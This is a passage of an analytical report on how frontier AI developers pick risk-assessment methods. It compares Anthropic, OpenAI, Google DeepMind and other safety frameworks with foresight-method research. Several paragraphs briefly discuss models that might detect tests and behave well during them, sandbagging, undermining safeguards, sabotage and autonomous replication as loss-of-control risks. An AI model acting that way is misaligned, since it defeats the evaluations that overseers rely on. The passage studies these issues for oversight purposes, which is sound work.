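Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds. They at first viewed the change rather negatively, particularly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause, but became more favourable. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, used its escape clause and been tempted to argue that its models added little risk, or openly dropped the promise. They prefer the last option. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model passes a very high bar for capability and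 Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

Mowshowitz is much more critical. The industry recommendations call for developers to give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and he points out that Anthropic would decide whether its own argument was strong. He finds no condition in the policy that must be met before a release. He also repeats another critic's point that a company that can't trust its own measurements when they might trigger a pause has shown that voluntary self-governance doesn't work. Even so, he agrees that a report that cannot block a release is more likely to be honest and complete.

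Both sides therefore accept that the consequences of a finding affect how candidly a company reports it, which is a large part of the institutional view. They disagree about whether the extra candour is worth the lost commitment. It is also unclear how much candour Anthropic gained, because investors, customers and regulators read Risk Reports too, and an alarming one would still hurt the company. If Karnofsky is right, the reports should contain unfavourable conclusions that Anthropic would previously have had trouble publishing.

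### Missing probabilities

A year before version 3, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) had argued that incentives explain the gaps in developers' methods. Its writers were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none provided for estimating probabilities, specified how much remaining risk the company would accept, or allowed adequately for tests that fail to detect a dangerous ability. The frameworks also focused on listing particular risks and guarding against each, without estimating the total risk. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the chance at which it would stop.

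Collman and colleagues think an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether AI developers should exist. They think this gives developers a strong incentive to avoid producing such an estimate, in ways the companies can plausibly deny. This would explain a preference for capability tests over methods that give a probability of harm.

The argument depends on their belief that the true risk is very high, because a company that expected a low number would have good reason to publish it. They concede that they can only guess how much honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism each contributed to the gaps. Habit is also an institutional cause, but it needs a different remedy from cynicism. The finding is partly out of date, since OpenAI now says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm.

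### Is there a better method to choose?

Developers can reply that nobody has shown them a better method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods are state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use state-of-the-art methods. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace depend on engineers being able to specify in advance how a system might fail, and general-purpose AI has too many uses, users and settings for them to do that.

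Nobody can check the results against experience either. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A company might therefore withhold a probability to avoid presenting a guess as a measurement.

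Jackson and colleagues similarly explain the growing use of expert elicitation. Assessors turn to experts partly because existing tests don't capture attacks with several steps and an opponent who adapts. These assessors are choosing a method to suit the problem, although this moves the uncertainty from the test to the experts' judgement without removing it.

This reply explains why developers have no validated probability. It explains less well why they would have no probability at all, since they could already give a rough range with stated assumptions. Jackson and colleagues think building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because this reveals assumptions and missing evidence. They also say commercial and geopolitical incentives push developers towards understating their systems' risks.

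The immaturity of the science is also consistent with the institutional theories. Cohen and colleagues described organisations that don't understand their own methods, and DiMaggio and Powell expected uncertainty to encourage copying. If five methods are all unproven, a company can't use the risk to choose between them, so the choice is likely to depend on its budget, its habits and what its competitors do. This explanation clears developers of some of the bad motives that critics attribute to them, but it implies that the institution has more influence over the method.

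Ziosi and colleagues separate missing knowledge from poor practice. They sort open problems by whether researchers lack a consensus, frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what is already agreed. Their chapters on analysing and evaluating risk contain 15 of these problems.

| Kind of problem | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No scientific or technical consensus | 5 | Keeping capability tests valid as models improve; inferring real-world effects from test results |
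| Poor fit with established risk management | 6 | Combining test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift trials; judging the total of very different risks |
| Poor implementation | 4 | Independent outside assessment; monitoring after release; consistent limits on acceptable risk; oversight of models used only inside the company |

Eleven of the 15 problems are ones that a well-meaning company could not fix just by following accepted practice, though the list is illustrative and the numbers are only a rough guide. The other four, the failures of implementation, concern who checks the developer, what it must disclose and when it must act, and none is mainly about how to measure a danger. This suggests that institutional interests have the most influence over the arrangements around an assessment, and that ignorance accounts for more of the weakness in the measurements themselves. The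 division isn't perfect, because companies also influence which scientific questions receive funding and access to models.

### When developers act on bad news

Institutional interests do not always prevail. Anthropic used methods that could produce results that would be burdensome to act on, and it acted on them when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky says the safeguards required continuing work across many teams and drew complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. OpenAI accepted a similar risk to its customers' work when it classified Astra as Critical.

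These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the institutional view. But companies have less reason to announce unfavourable results that made no difference, so outsiders can't tell how many others there were.

Both companies could also respond with safeguards and keep working. Karnofsky described pressure around findings that would have required a pause of perhaps several years, and neither of these findings required such a pause.

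## What studies of foresight practice found

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, usually to help a government, company or research funder decide what to do now. Its practitioners use some of the same methods as AI developers, including expert panels, scenarios and trend extrapolation, and have left a much larger record of which methods they chose. Foresight researchers have compared hundreds of exercises on subjects from farming to energy supply, whereas a comparison of AI developers covers about a dozen companies.

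### Popper's 886 exercises

Popper (2008), in *How are foresight methods selected?*, studied how organisers of foresight exercises actually choose their methods. Most writing on foresight instead tells them how they should choose. He used databases that a European monitoring network and a Spanish-language project had built over four years. Correspondents in different countries found almost 2,000 exercises and described about half of them in detail. Of the 886 in the study, 583 came from European countries, 114 from South America, 109 from North America, and 44 from Japan, South Korea and Australia. The other 36 looked at Europe, Africa or Asia as a whole.

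The study covers 25 methods. Fifteen are qualitative, such as interviews, brainstorming and scenarios. Three are quantitative: trend extrapolation, computer modelling and bibliometrics (statistics on publications). Six are semi-quantitative, meaning they put numbers on people's judgements, as the Delphi method does. The last is a category for all other methods.

Literature reviews, expert panels and scenarios were the most common foresight methods. Expert panels appeared in 440 exercises, about half the total, and Delphi in 15%. Trend extrapolation was the only quantitative method among the 14 most common. Exercises used five or six methods on average, though the number varied widely.

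Popper tested two hypotheses. The first was that organisers choose methods for their intrinsic attributes, such as being qualitative or relying on evidence, expertise, interaction or creativity. The second was that the needs and conditions of the exercise influence the choice. The hypotheses are compatible, and Popper considers both confirmed. The second covers both what an exercise should produce and who pays for it, so the two hypotheses don't correspond to problem fit and institutional convenience. The ratings of the 11 individual factors are more useful.

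| Factor | Influence | Examples of what Popper observed |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the method | Very high | Qualitative methods dominate |
| Combination with other methods | Very high | Brainstorming often accompanies Delphi |
| Capabilities of the method | Fairly high | Organisers favour expertise and evidence over interaction and creativity |
| Region and its research spending | Fairly high | Roadmapping (drawing up a timeline for related technologies) is common in North America |
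| Expected outputs | Fairly high | Forecasts rely more on extrapolation and modelling |
| Geographical scale | Moderate | Exercises below the national level make less use of roadmapping and modelling |
| Time horizon | Moderate | Scenarios become more common as the horizon lengthens, and Delphi less common |
| Number of participants | Moderate | Delphi is more common in large exercises |
| Sponsor | Moderate | Exercises for non-state bodies average six methods, and those for governments or businesses four |
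| Subject | Low | Methods are similar across seven sectors, from manufacturing to education |
| Target audience | Low | Methods are similar whether the audience is government, firms or researchers |

The choice of method depended partly on the expected output. Exercises that set research priorities made more use of literature reviews and expert panels. But some organisers produced technology roadmaps without the roadmapping method, by combining panels, workshops and literature reviews, and one European project used Delphi to develop a scenario of success for 2015. When several methods can produce the same output, organisers may choose among them based on budget or habit.

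Some factors affect the choice of method through both problem fit and convenience. Popper suggests that local exercises seldom use roadmapping because local governments rarely have the power to launch large science programmes, which is a matter of fit. International exercises use brainstorming less because it is hard to bring experts from many countries together, which is a legitimate reason but one of convenience.

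### Lock-in to early tools

South American exercises were more likely than others to use structural analysis (mapping how the variables in a system affect one another), stakeholder mapping and relevance trees (breaking a subject down into its parts). Popper attributes this to a "latent methodological lock-in" caused by the region's early practitioners. The people who run a region's first exercises may train their successors, write the manuals and advise new sponsors, so their tools can become standard even for problems that other tools would suit better.

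Popper mentions lock-in only briefly and doesn't name the practitioners or trace how their tools spread. *Combining Foresight Methods for Impacts* (Keenan, 2007), a presentation on about 800 exercises from the European database, offers some support. It lists 13 uses of structural analysis worldwide, and its regional percentages imply that nine of them were in Latin America, which accounted for only 24 of the exercises. But Keenan adds that local exercises in France and Spain are also known to have used structural analysis and that the database covers these poorly, so South America may look more unusual than it is.

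A regional preference could also exist because a region's problems call for certain methods. Lock-in is a more convincing explanation when a method persists while the problems change, as may have happened in Japan. *The evolution of the use of Foresight methods* (Saritas and Burmaoglu, 2015) reports that Japan's national exercises relied mainly on Delphi from 1971, and that the ninth and tenth added horizon scanning, scenarios and roadmapping. But Japan may have kept using Delphi because repeating the same kind of survey lets researchers compare answers across decades. An early start also doesn't guarantee lock-in. Americans invented Delphi, but Popper found no use of it in more than 100 North American exercises.

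### Problems with the ratings

Popper arrived at the ratings by reading charts of how often each method appeared. He ran no statistical tests, set no rule for what counts as high or moderate influence, and did not interview the people who had chosen the methods.

Popper also examined most factors one at a time, although they overlap. For example, agricultural exercises seemed to use more methods than others, but he explains that many of them were South American, and South American exercises used more methods in general. *Comparing foresight "style" in six world regions* (Keenan and Popper, 2008) found that the subjects of exercises vary markedly between regions. Comparing regions therefore partly means comparing subjects, and the charts can't separate the two.

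Some differences may come from how the correspondents collected the data. The form for Latin America listed 33 methods, so its users had more boxes to tick. Keenan's earlier figures, in which only 24 of 755 exercises were from Latin America, averaged just under four methods per exercise instead of five or six.

The "very high" rating for the nature of the method is close to circular. Popper gave it because qualitative methods were the most popular, but their popularity is what the study was trying to explain. Excluding the catch-all category, 15 of the 24 methods on the list were qualitative, as were ten of the 13 most common. A random draw of 13 from the 24 would include at least ten qualitative methods about 12% of the time. This check is crude because it ignores how often organisers used each method, but it suggests that the rating is too high.

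The rating for combinations has a similar problem, because two popular methods will often appear together by chance. Readers can use Keenan's figures to compare how often methods appeared together against how common they were overall.

| Exercises that used | Share that also used | Share of all exercises using the second method |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | Literature review: 65% | 55% |
| Delphi | Brainstorming: 42% | 20% |
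| Roadmapping | Key technologies (listing the most important technologies for an industry or country): 55% | 15% |

Expert panels and literature reviews are often used together mostly because both are common. Brainstorming and Delphi surveys appear together much more often than chance would explain, as do lists of key technologies and roadmaps. Organisers may have good reasons for these combinations, since brainstorming can supply the questions for a Delphi survey and a list of key technologies shows what to put on a roadmap. A strong link between methods could therefore reflect either habit or how well the methods suit the problem.

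Delphi was rare in exercises with fewer than 50 participants, but Popper acknowledges that these exercises may have been small because their organisers had not chosen Delphi. He rates the influence of expected outputs on the choice of method as fairly high, but part of the evidence is that exercises producing scenarios use scenarios as a method, a link he calls obvious.

The low rating for subject is weak evidence against problem fit, because Popper sorted subjects by industry, and organisations in different industries may ask the same question. For example, an energy ministry and a health ministry may both want to know which technologies to fund. If they do, problem fit predicts that they will use the same methods. The fairly high rating for outputs is better evidence about purpose, and it supports problem fit.

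The study doesn't provide much evidence about institutional convenience either, because its 11 factors do not include the budget, the deadline or the skills of the staff. The closest factor is national research spending, which is a poor guide to what a particular team could afford. Countries that spent less on research used more methods per exercise, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple shortage of money. The longer Latin American form may account for some of this. Popper also warns that the databases under-represent exercises by companies and in defence, which are probably the closest to the work of AI developers and safety institutes.

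He nevertheless concludes that "intuition, insight, impulsiveness" and sometimes "inexperience or irresponsibility" have dominated the choice of methods. None of the 11 factors measures any of these, so this conclusion is better understood as the opinion of someone with about a decade of experience in the field. It may well be right. A year later, in *Mapping Foresight*, a report for the European Commission, Popper (2009) described foresight practice as a systematic effort and "not a matter of fashion". This description is noticeably more favorable, but it doesn't directly contradict his earlier conclusion because it concerns foresight as a whole.

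### Later studies

Later studies found that a few methods dominate, but they explain this differently. Keenan and Popper found that some regions prefer particular methods, while the number of participants and the target audiences are similar across regions. This fits the 2008 ratings but doesn't independently confirm them, because both papers appeared in the same year and analysed much the same data.

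Saritas and Burmaoglu disagree with Popper about the influence of the subject on the choice of method. They collected 2,659 publications on foresight, reduced the 4,424 author keywords to 68 methods, and mapped how close the methods were to different academic fields. For example, environmental science was close to horizon scanning and benefit-cost analysis, while operations research was close to text mining and game theory. They concluded that the scope and focus of an exercise are an important influence on which methods are chosen.

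Their evidence is weaker than Popper's. The 68 "methods" include neuroimaging, hindsight bias and autobiographical memory, which presumably come from psychological research on how people think about the future. Some of the apparent links between fields and methods therefore reflect different meanings of the word "foresight". Training could also explain the links, since operations researchers learn game theory whatever problem they later work on. That would be an institutional influence, even though it looks like a match between subject and method.

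The same paper lists ten typical criteria for choosing a method, including available resources, time and practitioners' skills. Saritas and Burmaoglu say that practitioners are often tied to particular tools, and that consultants are often tempted to offer different customers the same methods. Keenan also calls competence in a method "often a key factor". Both sources support the institutional view, but they report experience in the field and do not measure how often this happens.

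Gibson, Daim and colleagues (2018), in *Technology Foresight*, analysed 196 articles and proposed choosing methods by purpose, time horizon, subject, uncertainty and available resources. They warn that Delphi, scenarios and roadmapping may cost too much for small firms. In a study they cite, small and medium-sized companies lacked planning and research departments, and their exercises lasted only three to six months. Yet they also include scenario analysis among the methods the literature most often mentions for small firms, so the cost of a method evidently depends on how thoroughly an organisation carries it out. Their framework is advice on how to choose methods, and they did not test how organisations had made their choices.

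They also found growing use of text mining and bibliometrics. Keenan had counted only seven uses of bibliometrics, so the choice of methods changes over time. Practitioners may have adopted these techniques because better software made them more informative, as problem fit predicts. They may also have had the software available and wanted a use for it, as in the garbage can theory.

Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, compared four published lists of methods. Ten methods appeared on all four lists, while 43 appeared on only one, and Hines estimates that practitioners regularly use fewer than a dozen. He also describes interviews with 14 practitioners working in or with American corporations, which fill part of the gap in Popper's coverage of business. The practitioners named 24 methods, but scenario planning and trend analysis made up about a third of all mentions,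 so the concentration on a few familiar methods extends beyond public bodies.

Counting methods this way can hide differences within each method. Hines cites a review that found more than 20 ways to develop scenarios, and Popper would count them all as one method. If organisers adapted their scenarios to each problem, their choices would still look the same in Popper's data.

Hines repeats Popper's conclusion about intuition and finds no widely used framework for selecting methods. Magruk (2015), in *The process of selection of the main research methods in foresight*, also repeats Popper's conclusion, citing his own observation and the literature. He insists that organisers should always set the aim before choosing the method. Neither offers new data on how organisers choose, and the conclusion has become widely accepted without anyone having tested it.

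Relying on intuition may also be more reasonable than the verdict implies. Magruk calculates that six methods can be chosen from a list of 33 in 1,107,568 ways, too many for any organiser to compare, so everyone needs some rule of thumb. Hines points out that the oil company Shell produced the field's most admired scenarios, in the early 1970s, without a formal method. Pierre Wack, who worked on them, said he could not explain how he had done it.

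### Comparison with AI risk assessment

Foresight exercises rarely decide whether a product can go on sale. Popper lists their outputs as recommendations, trend analyses, scenarios, priorities, lists of technologies, forecasts and roadmaps. A ministry can ignore a scenario, but an AI developer may have to delay a release if its model crosses a capability threshold.

These higher stakes could make AI developers choose their methods more carefully or less honestly. A developer that misses a dangerous ability may find out within weeks of release, so it has more reason to replace a method that performs badly than the organisers of an exercise about 2050, who may never learn whether another method would have worked better. But an unwelcome finding could put a launch at risk, which gives the developer a reason to avoid methods likely to produce one. The foresight studies can't show how far this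 second incentive would outweigh the first, because the exercises they cover seldom affect a launch.

Qualitative methods are also unlikely to dominate tests of what a model can do. Foresight practitioners study events that haven't happened, but a developer can test an existing model with benchmarks or a red team. Popper's 25 methods include nothing comparable to red-teaming or an uplift trial. His results are more relevant to questions that testing the model can't answer, such as how rivals will respond to its release. Developers need much the same panels and scenario workshops as other organisations to answer those questions, and they may choose among them just as informally.

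Lock-in could easily occur in AI, because it doesn't depend on high stakes. A firm that specialises in red-teaming has the same incentive as a foresight consultant to recommend what it already sells. The many safety frameworks modelled on Anthropic's may be an example of lock-in, but their similarity doesn't prove it, just as South America's use of structural analysis doesn't. Better evidence would be two safety institutes that assessed the same risk differently because their founders had different training.

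A study of AI developers could collect much of the information that the foresight databases lack. For each assessment, researchers would need to record the question, budget, deadline, staff skills and rejected methods. They would also need to interview the people who chose the method, ideally before anyone knew the assessment's result.

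## Threat modelling in the developers' published frameworks

The foresight databases record which methods organisers used, but not why they chose them. AI developers publish some of their reasoning in safety frameworks, which describe the harms they are concerned about. Threat modelling should connect each harm to a test that would give warning of it. If developers choose methods to suit the risk, readers should be able to follow that connection.

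### From attacker to test

Assessors begin with an actor, such as a criminal group, and a goal. They write out the steps the actor would have to complete, called the pathway, and look for the one that now stops most people who try. They then ask what ability would get an actor past that step. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the test has to show whether a model has it.

Suppose a group with some technical skill wants to shut down a well-defended electricity company until it pays a ransom. The group must complete four steps, with these invented chances of success:

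| Step | Chance without AI | Overall chance if AI made this step certain |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 2% | 10% |
| Stay unnoticed | 50% | 0.4% |
| Reach the systems that control the supply | 40% | 0.5% |
| Disrupt them for long enough | 50% | 0.4% |

Without AI, the group's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at the four steps, 0.2%. An AI model that made entry certain would multiply this by 50, while making any other step certain would multiply it by at most 2.5. Criminals usually fail at entry because a careful company has already repaired the publicly known flaws in its software, and few people can find new ones. The ability that matters is therefore finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and building working attacks on them without an expert's guidance. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes much the same ability. To test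 for it, a developer could give the model isolated copies of such software and count the working attacks it builds, since a quiz about computer security would not show whether the model can do this.

Other actors may require a different test. An intelligence agency already employs people who find new flaws, so its main limit may be staff time, and the test would then measure how much of an operation the model can carry out unaided. The main obstacle can also change. If a model raises the group's chance of entry to 40%, reaching the control systems is still as hard as before, so a test of finding flaws no longer covers everything that limits the attackers.

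Other risks require different evidence. For biological risks, the obstacle to causing harm may be practical skill, which only a laboratory trial can test. For loss of control, the model itself is the actor, so assessors also need to know how it tends to behave, what it can access, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

### How much of the chain developers publish

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, describes the procedure most clearly. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It then runs "early warning evaluations" based on these paths. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

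The thresholds omit most of this reasoning. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold doesn't specify an actor, obstacle or test. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies actors with low to medium resources, but refers to "reference scenarios" without describing them. Google DeepMind may well have detailed threat models that it keeps private because some of the detail could help attackers, but outsiders can't check whether its tests follow from them.

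Meta publishes more of its scenarios. In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta lists what would have to become possible for known biological weapons to spread, including small groups of low or moderate skill reliably carrying out complex laboratory work. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Describing the obstacle this way suggests gathering evidence from a laboratory trial with people of modest skill.

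OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs each threshold with the harm it could lead to and the safeguards it requires. OpenAI also bases its testing methods on the expected attacker. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and would consider fine-tuning (further training) if it planned to publish the model's weights. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" (scores) for automated tests in advance, but the framework doesn't list them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, and refers readers to the reports on individual models.

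Microsoft's lowest level of weapons risk includes models that refuse dangerous requests. Refusal is a safeguard that an attacker may get around, so the definition mixes what a model can do with the safeguards against its misuse.

Anthropic has moved one threshold closer to a full threat model. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at a model that can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. Version 3.1, adopted in April, set the threshold at significant help to threat actors and named no particular obstacle.

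The revision made the threshold harder to reach by requiring the model to replace a specialist, not just provide significant help. It also made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the possible harm required from far worse than COVID-19 to as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat more closely. This is plausible, because a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would have had no reason to lower the level of harm required.

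Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped specifying these tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. The change lets assessors adopt a better test as soon as one exists, but it also lets them choose a test after seeing what the model can do.

### The same risk at six companies

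The table lists the evidence that would establish whether a model has crossed each threshold. The entries for Meta, xAI and Microsoft are based on the policies METR compared in December 2025. OpenAI's entries come from its Preparedness Framework and leave out its separate framework for legal requirements.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
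| Biological misuse | Evaluations chosen for each assessment, and an argument based on them | Automated tests, then expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluation if needed | Early warning evaluations and expert assessment | Whether the model uniquely enables a listed scenario | Mainly benchmark scores | In-depth assessment against qualitative levels |
| Cyber misuse | No threshold | Automated tests, then deeper investigation if needed | Early warning evaluations and expert assessment | Whether the model uniquely enables a listed scenario | Mainly benchmark scores | In-depth assessment against qualitative levels |
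| Automated AI research | Ability to replace its researchers, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Automated tests and deeper investigation, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Evaluations and its own record of faster AI development | Not covered | No separate category | In-depth assessment, as part of "advanced autonomy" |
| Loss of control | The model's abilities, tendencies and access, and how the company monitors it | No threshold; a subject for research | Evaluations of stealth and awareness of its situation, then regular risk assessments | Not covered | Mainly benchmark scores | Only as part of "advanced autonomy" |

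The companies agree most closely about who might misuse a model in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe someone with a basic technical background, Microsoft includes people with medium skill, and Google DeepMind describes people with low to medium resources. The companies differ more in the evidence they use to assess risk, which ranges from benchmark scores at xAI to laboratory studies at OpenAI. This is evidence against the idea that developers choose methods to suit the problem, since xAI's Grok is a general-purpose chatbot like its competitors' products. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI requires only automated tests for every model and orders further work when its leaders want more evidence.

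The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with the best AI models of 2023. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of participants succeed without AI, 15% with a model from 2023 and 30% with the new model. The new model triples the success rate relative to the first baseline and doubles it relative to the second. Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same trial and disagree about whether the help was significant.

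The developers disagree most sharply about cyber misuse, for which Anthropic has no threshold and OpenAI has declared a model Critical. This may be partly because they differ on how severe a harm must be to be included. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Many large cyberattacks would meet only OpenAI's definition. But OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold by saying that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, and such a catastrophe might well meet Anthropic's definition too.

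Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat faster AI progress as evidence of automated AI research, but they differ over how much faster it must be. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace, and OpenAI looks for one generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind says only that progress must accelerate "substantially" from historical rates.

Some of this agreement may come from copying. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which risks to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind cites both Anthropic and OpenAI.

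The companies differ even more over which risks to include. Of the 12 policies in METR's comparison, 11 named biological weapons or a broader category that includes them. Only six named automated AI research, and four named loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication (a model copying itself and sustaining its own operations). Meta's framework is among the most explicit in modelling biological threats, but it sets no threshold for automated AI research or for loss of control and related risks.

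### Different risks inside one company

On paper, OpenAI appears to have a standard method for assessing risk. It puts all three categories it tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) through the same procedure, starting with automated tests and adding more intensive work where needed. An internal group of company leaders decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs the further work.

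The evidence used in the procedure varies more from risk to risk. Laboratory studies make sense for biology but not for self-improvement. One indicator of the Critical level for self-improvement is that the company's own progress has sped up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it appears only after the acceleration has begun. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites both expert assessments and internal evaluations as grounds for concluding that Astra might be Critical.

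Google DeepMind assesses the risk of a model speeding up AI research differently from the risk of misuse, and its reason is unusually good. Tests for misuse have to be conservative because attackers may work harder than the company did to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. But the company doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself, so its own success at using the model to speed up that research is good evidence of what the model can do. This reasoning bases the method on who would be using the model, as threat modelling requires. The method is also convenient, since the company already has the data.

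xAI appears to use the same approach for every risk. It sets quantitative thresholds for both malicious use and loss of control. A fixed score is a reasonable measure of what a model knows about a dangerous subject, but it is poor evidence about loss of control if the model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and says it will report on their tendencies and its monitoring as well as their capabilities. Of the six companies, xAI comes closest to the pattern expected if companies chose methods for institutional convenience. The other companies that cover loss of control or AI research vary their evidence at least somewhat.

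### Ease of measurement as a stated reason

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria: a plausible path to severe harm, tests that closely reflect the potential for that harm, sufficient severity, an outcome that wasn't achievable without frontier AI, and harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A plausible and severe risk can therefore go untracked because nobody has a good enough test. This reverses the usual order of threat modelling, since the available methods help determine which risks the company tracks.

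OpenAI may classify capabilities that fall short of its criteria as "research categories". These include sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication, all of which are relevant to loss of control. OpenAI says that some of these capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others matter mainly because they could weaken its safeguards.

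There is a reasonable case for tracking only risks that can be measured, because a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything and might reassure people without protecting them. OpenAI also plans responses to some of the capabilities it doesn't track. If a model may be sandbagging, for example, OpenAI will try to overcome this or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's abilities. However, a company can leave a serious risk untracked by failing to build a test for it. OpenAI promises research and periodic reviews, but sets no deadline for moving a risk out of the research group.

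Google DeepMind has set a threshold for harmful manipulation without a settled way to measure it, and calls the threshold "exploratory" because the research is at an early stage. A model reaches the company's stealth threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Doubt about whether a model could do this therefore leads to further assessment, whereas under OpenAI's condition, doubt about how to measure a risk can keep it off the list.

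OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category partly because of the classified information involved. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon face the same secrecy, but all three name nuclear weapons among the threats they cover. Secrecy limits what all four companies can test but doesn't determine whether they set a threshold.

Anthropic also cites ease of measurement. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it calls "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. The phrase appeared in version 3.1 and remains in version 3.4. Anthropic gives two other reasons: AI research suits the current strengths of AI systems, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats.

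Those two reasons would justify starting with AI research even if it were hard to assess, but they don't justify leaving weapons development untested, since a model could speed up weapons research without transforming AI research first. Ease of measurement probably explains some of that omission. Anthropic at least says so openly, and its wording implies that the choice is temporary.

OpenAI gives the most direct statement of an institutional reason, which is based on its release schedule and not on how dangerous any model is. It says that it can now release better models more often, and that it is "as a result" important to adopt methods that scale, including automated tests suited to a faster pace. It adds that periodic deeper studies should check those tests.

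Anthropic faced similar time pressure in 2024 but changed its assessment schedule instead of its method. Its policy had required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and it found that this pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. It extended the interval to six months, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in algorithms). The change protected the quality of each assessment but allowed more time to pass between assessments.

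### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two thresholds it then had, but that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This supports problem fit, because Anthropic added a different kind of assessment when its evidence became less informative, without having declared the threshold crossed. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy removed that threshold.

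Anthropic has since revised the remaining threshold twice, in April and July. Version 3.1 required AI progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires it to be twice the fastest rate previously sustained without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 4 without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at 10. That is two and a half times the rate expected without AI, which would have been fast enough under version 3.1. If the fastest earlier rate was 10 units, version 3.4 would require 20.

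Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, progress may never speed up. This is a sensible argument about the risk, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach. A smaller change of wording has the same effect, because continued progress must now seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, where previously it only had to be possible. Crossing the threshold can oblige Anthropic to obtain an outside review or, if it has a clear lead over its competitors, to delay development. The company attributes the July change to issues that came up in discussion and cites no new evidence about AI progress. Its stated reason and its own interest both favour a threshold that is harder to reach.

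Google DeepMind allows for similar adjustments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates, and it may change the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. If progress is so fast that the safety margin is too small, it may test more often or adjust the alert. Raising an alert threshold after a false alarm is normal practice with any warning system, but here the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the alarm was false. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

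### Outside comparisons of the frameworks

METR checked the 12 policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. It recorded whether each policy contained each element and quoted the relevant passages. It did not score the policies, but counting the elements present in each one gives a rough ranking.

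| Elements present, out of nine | Companies |
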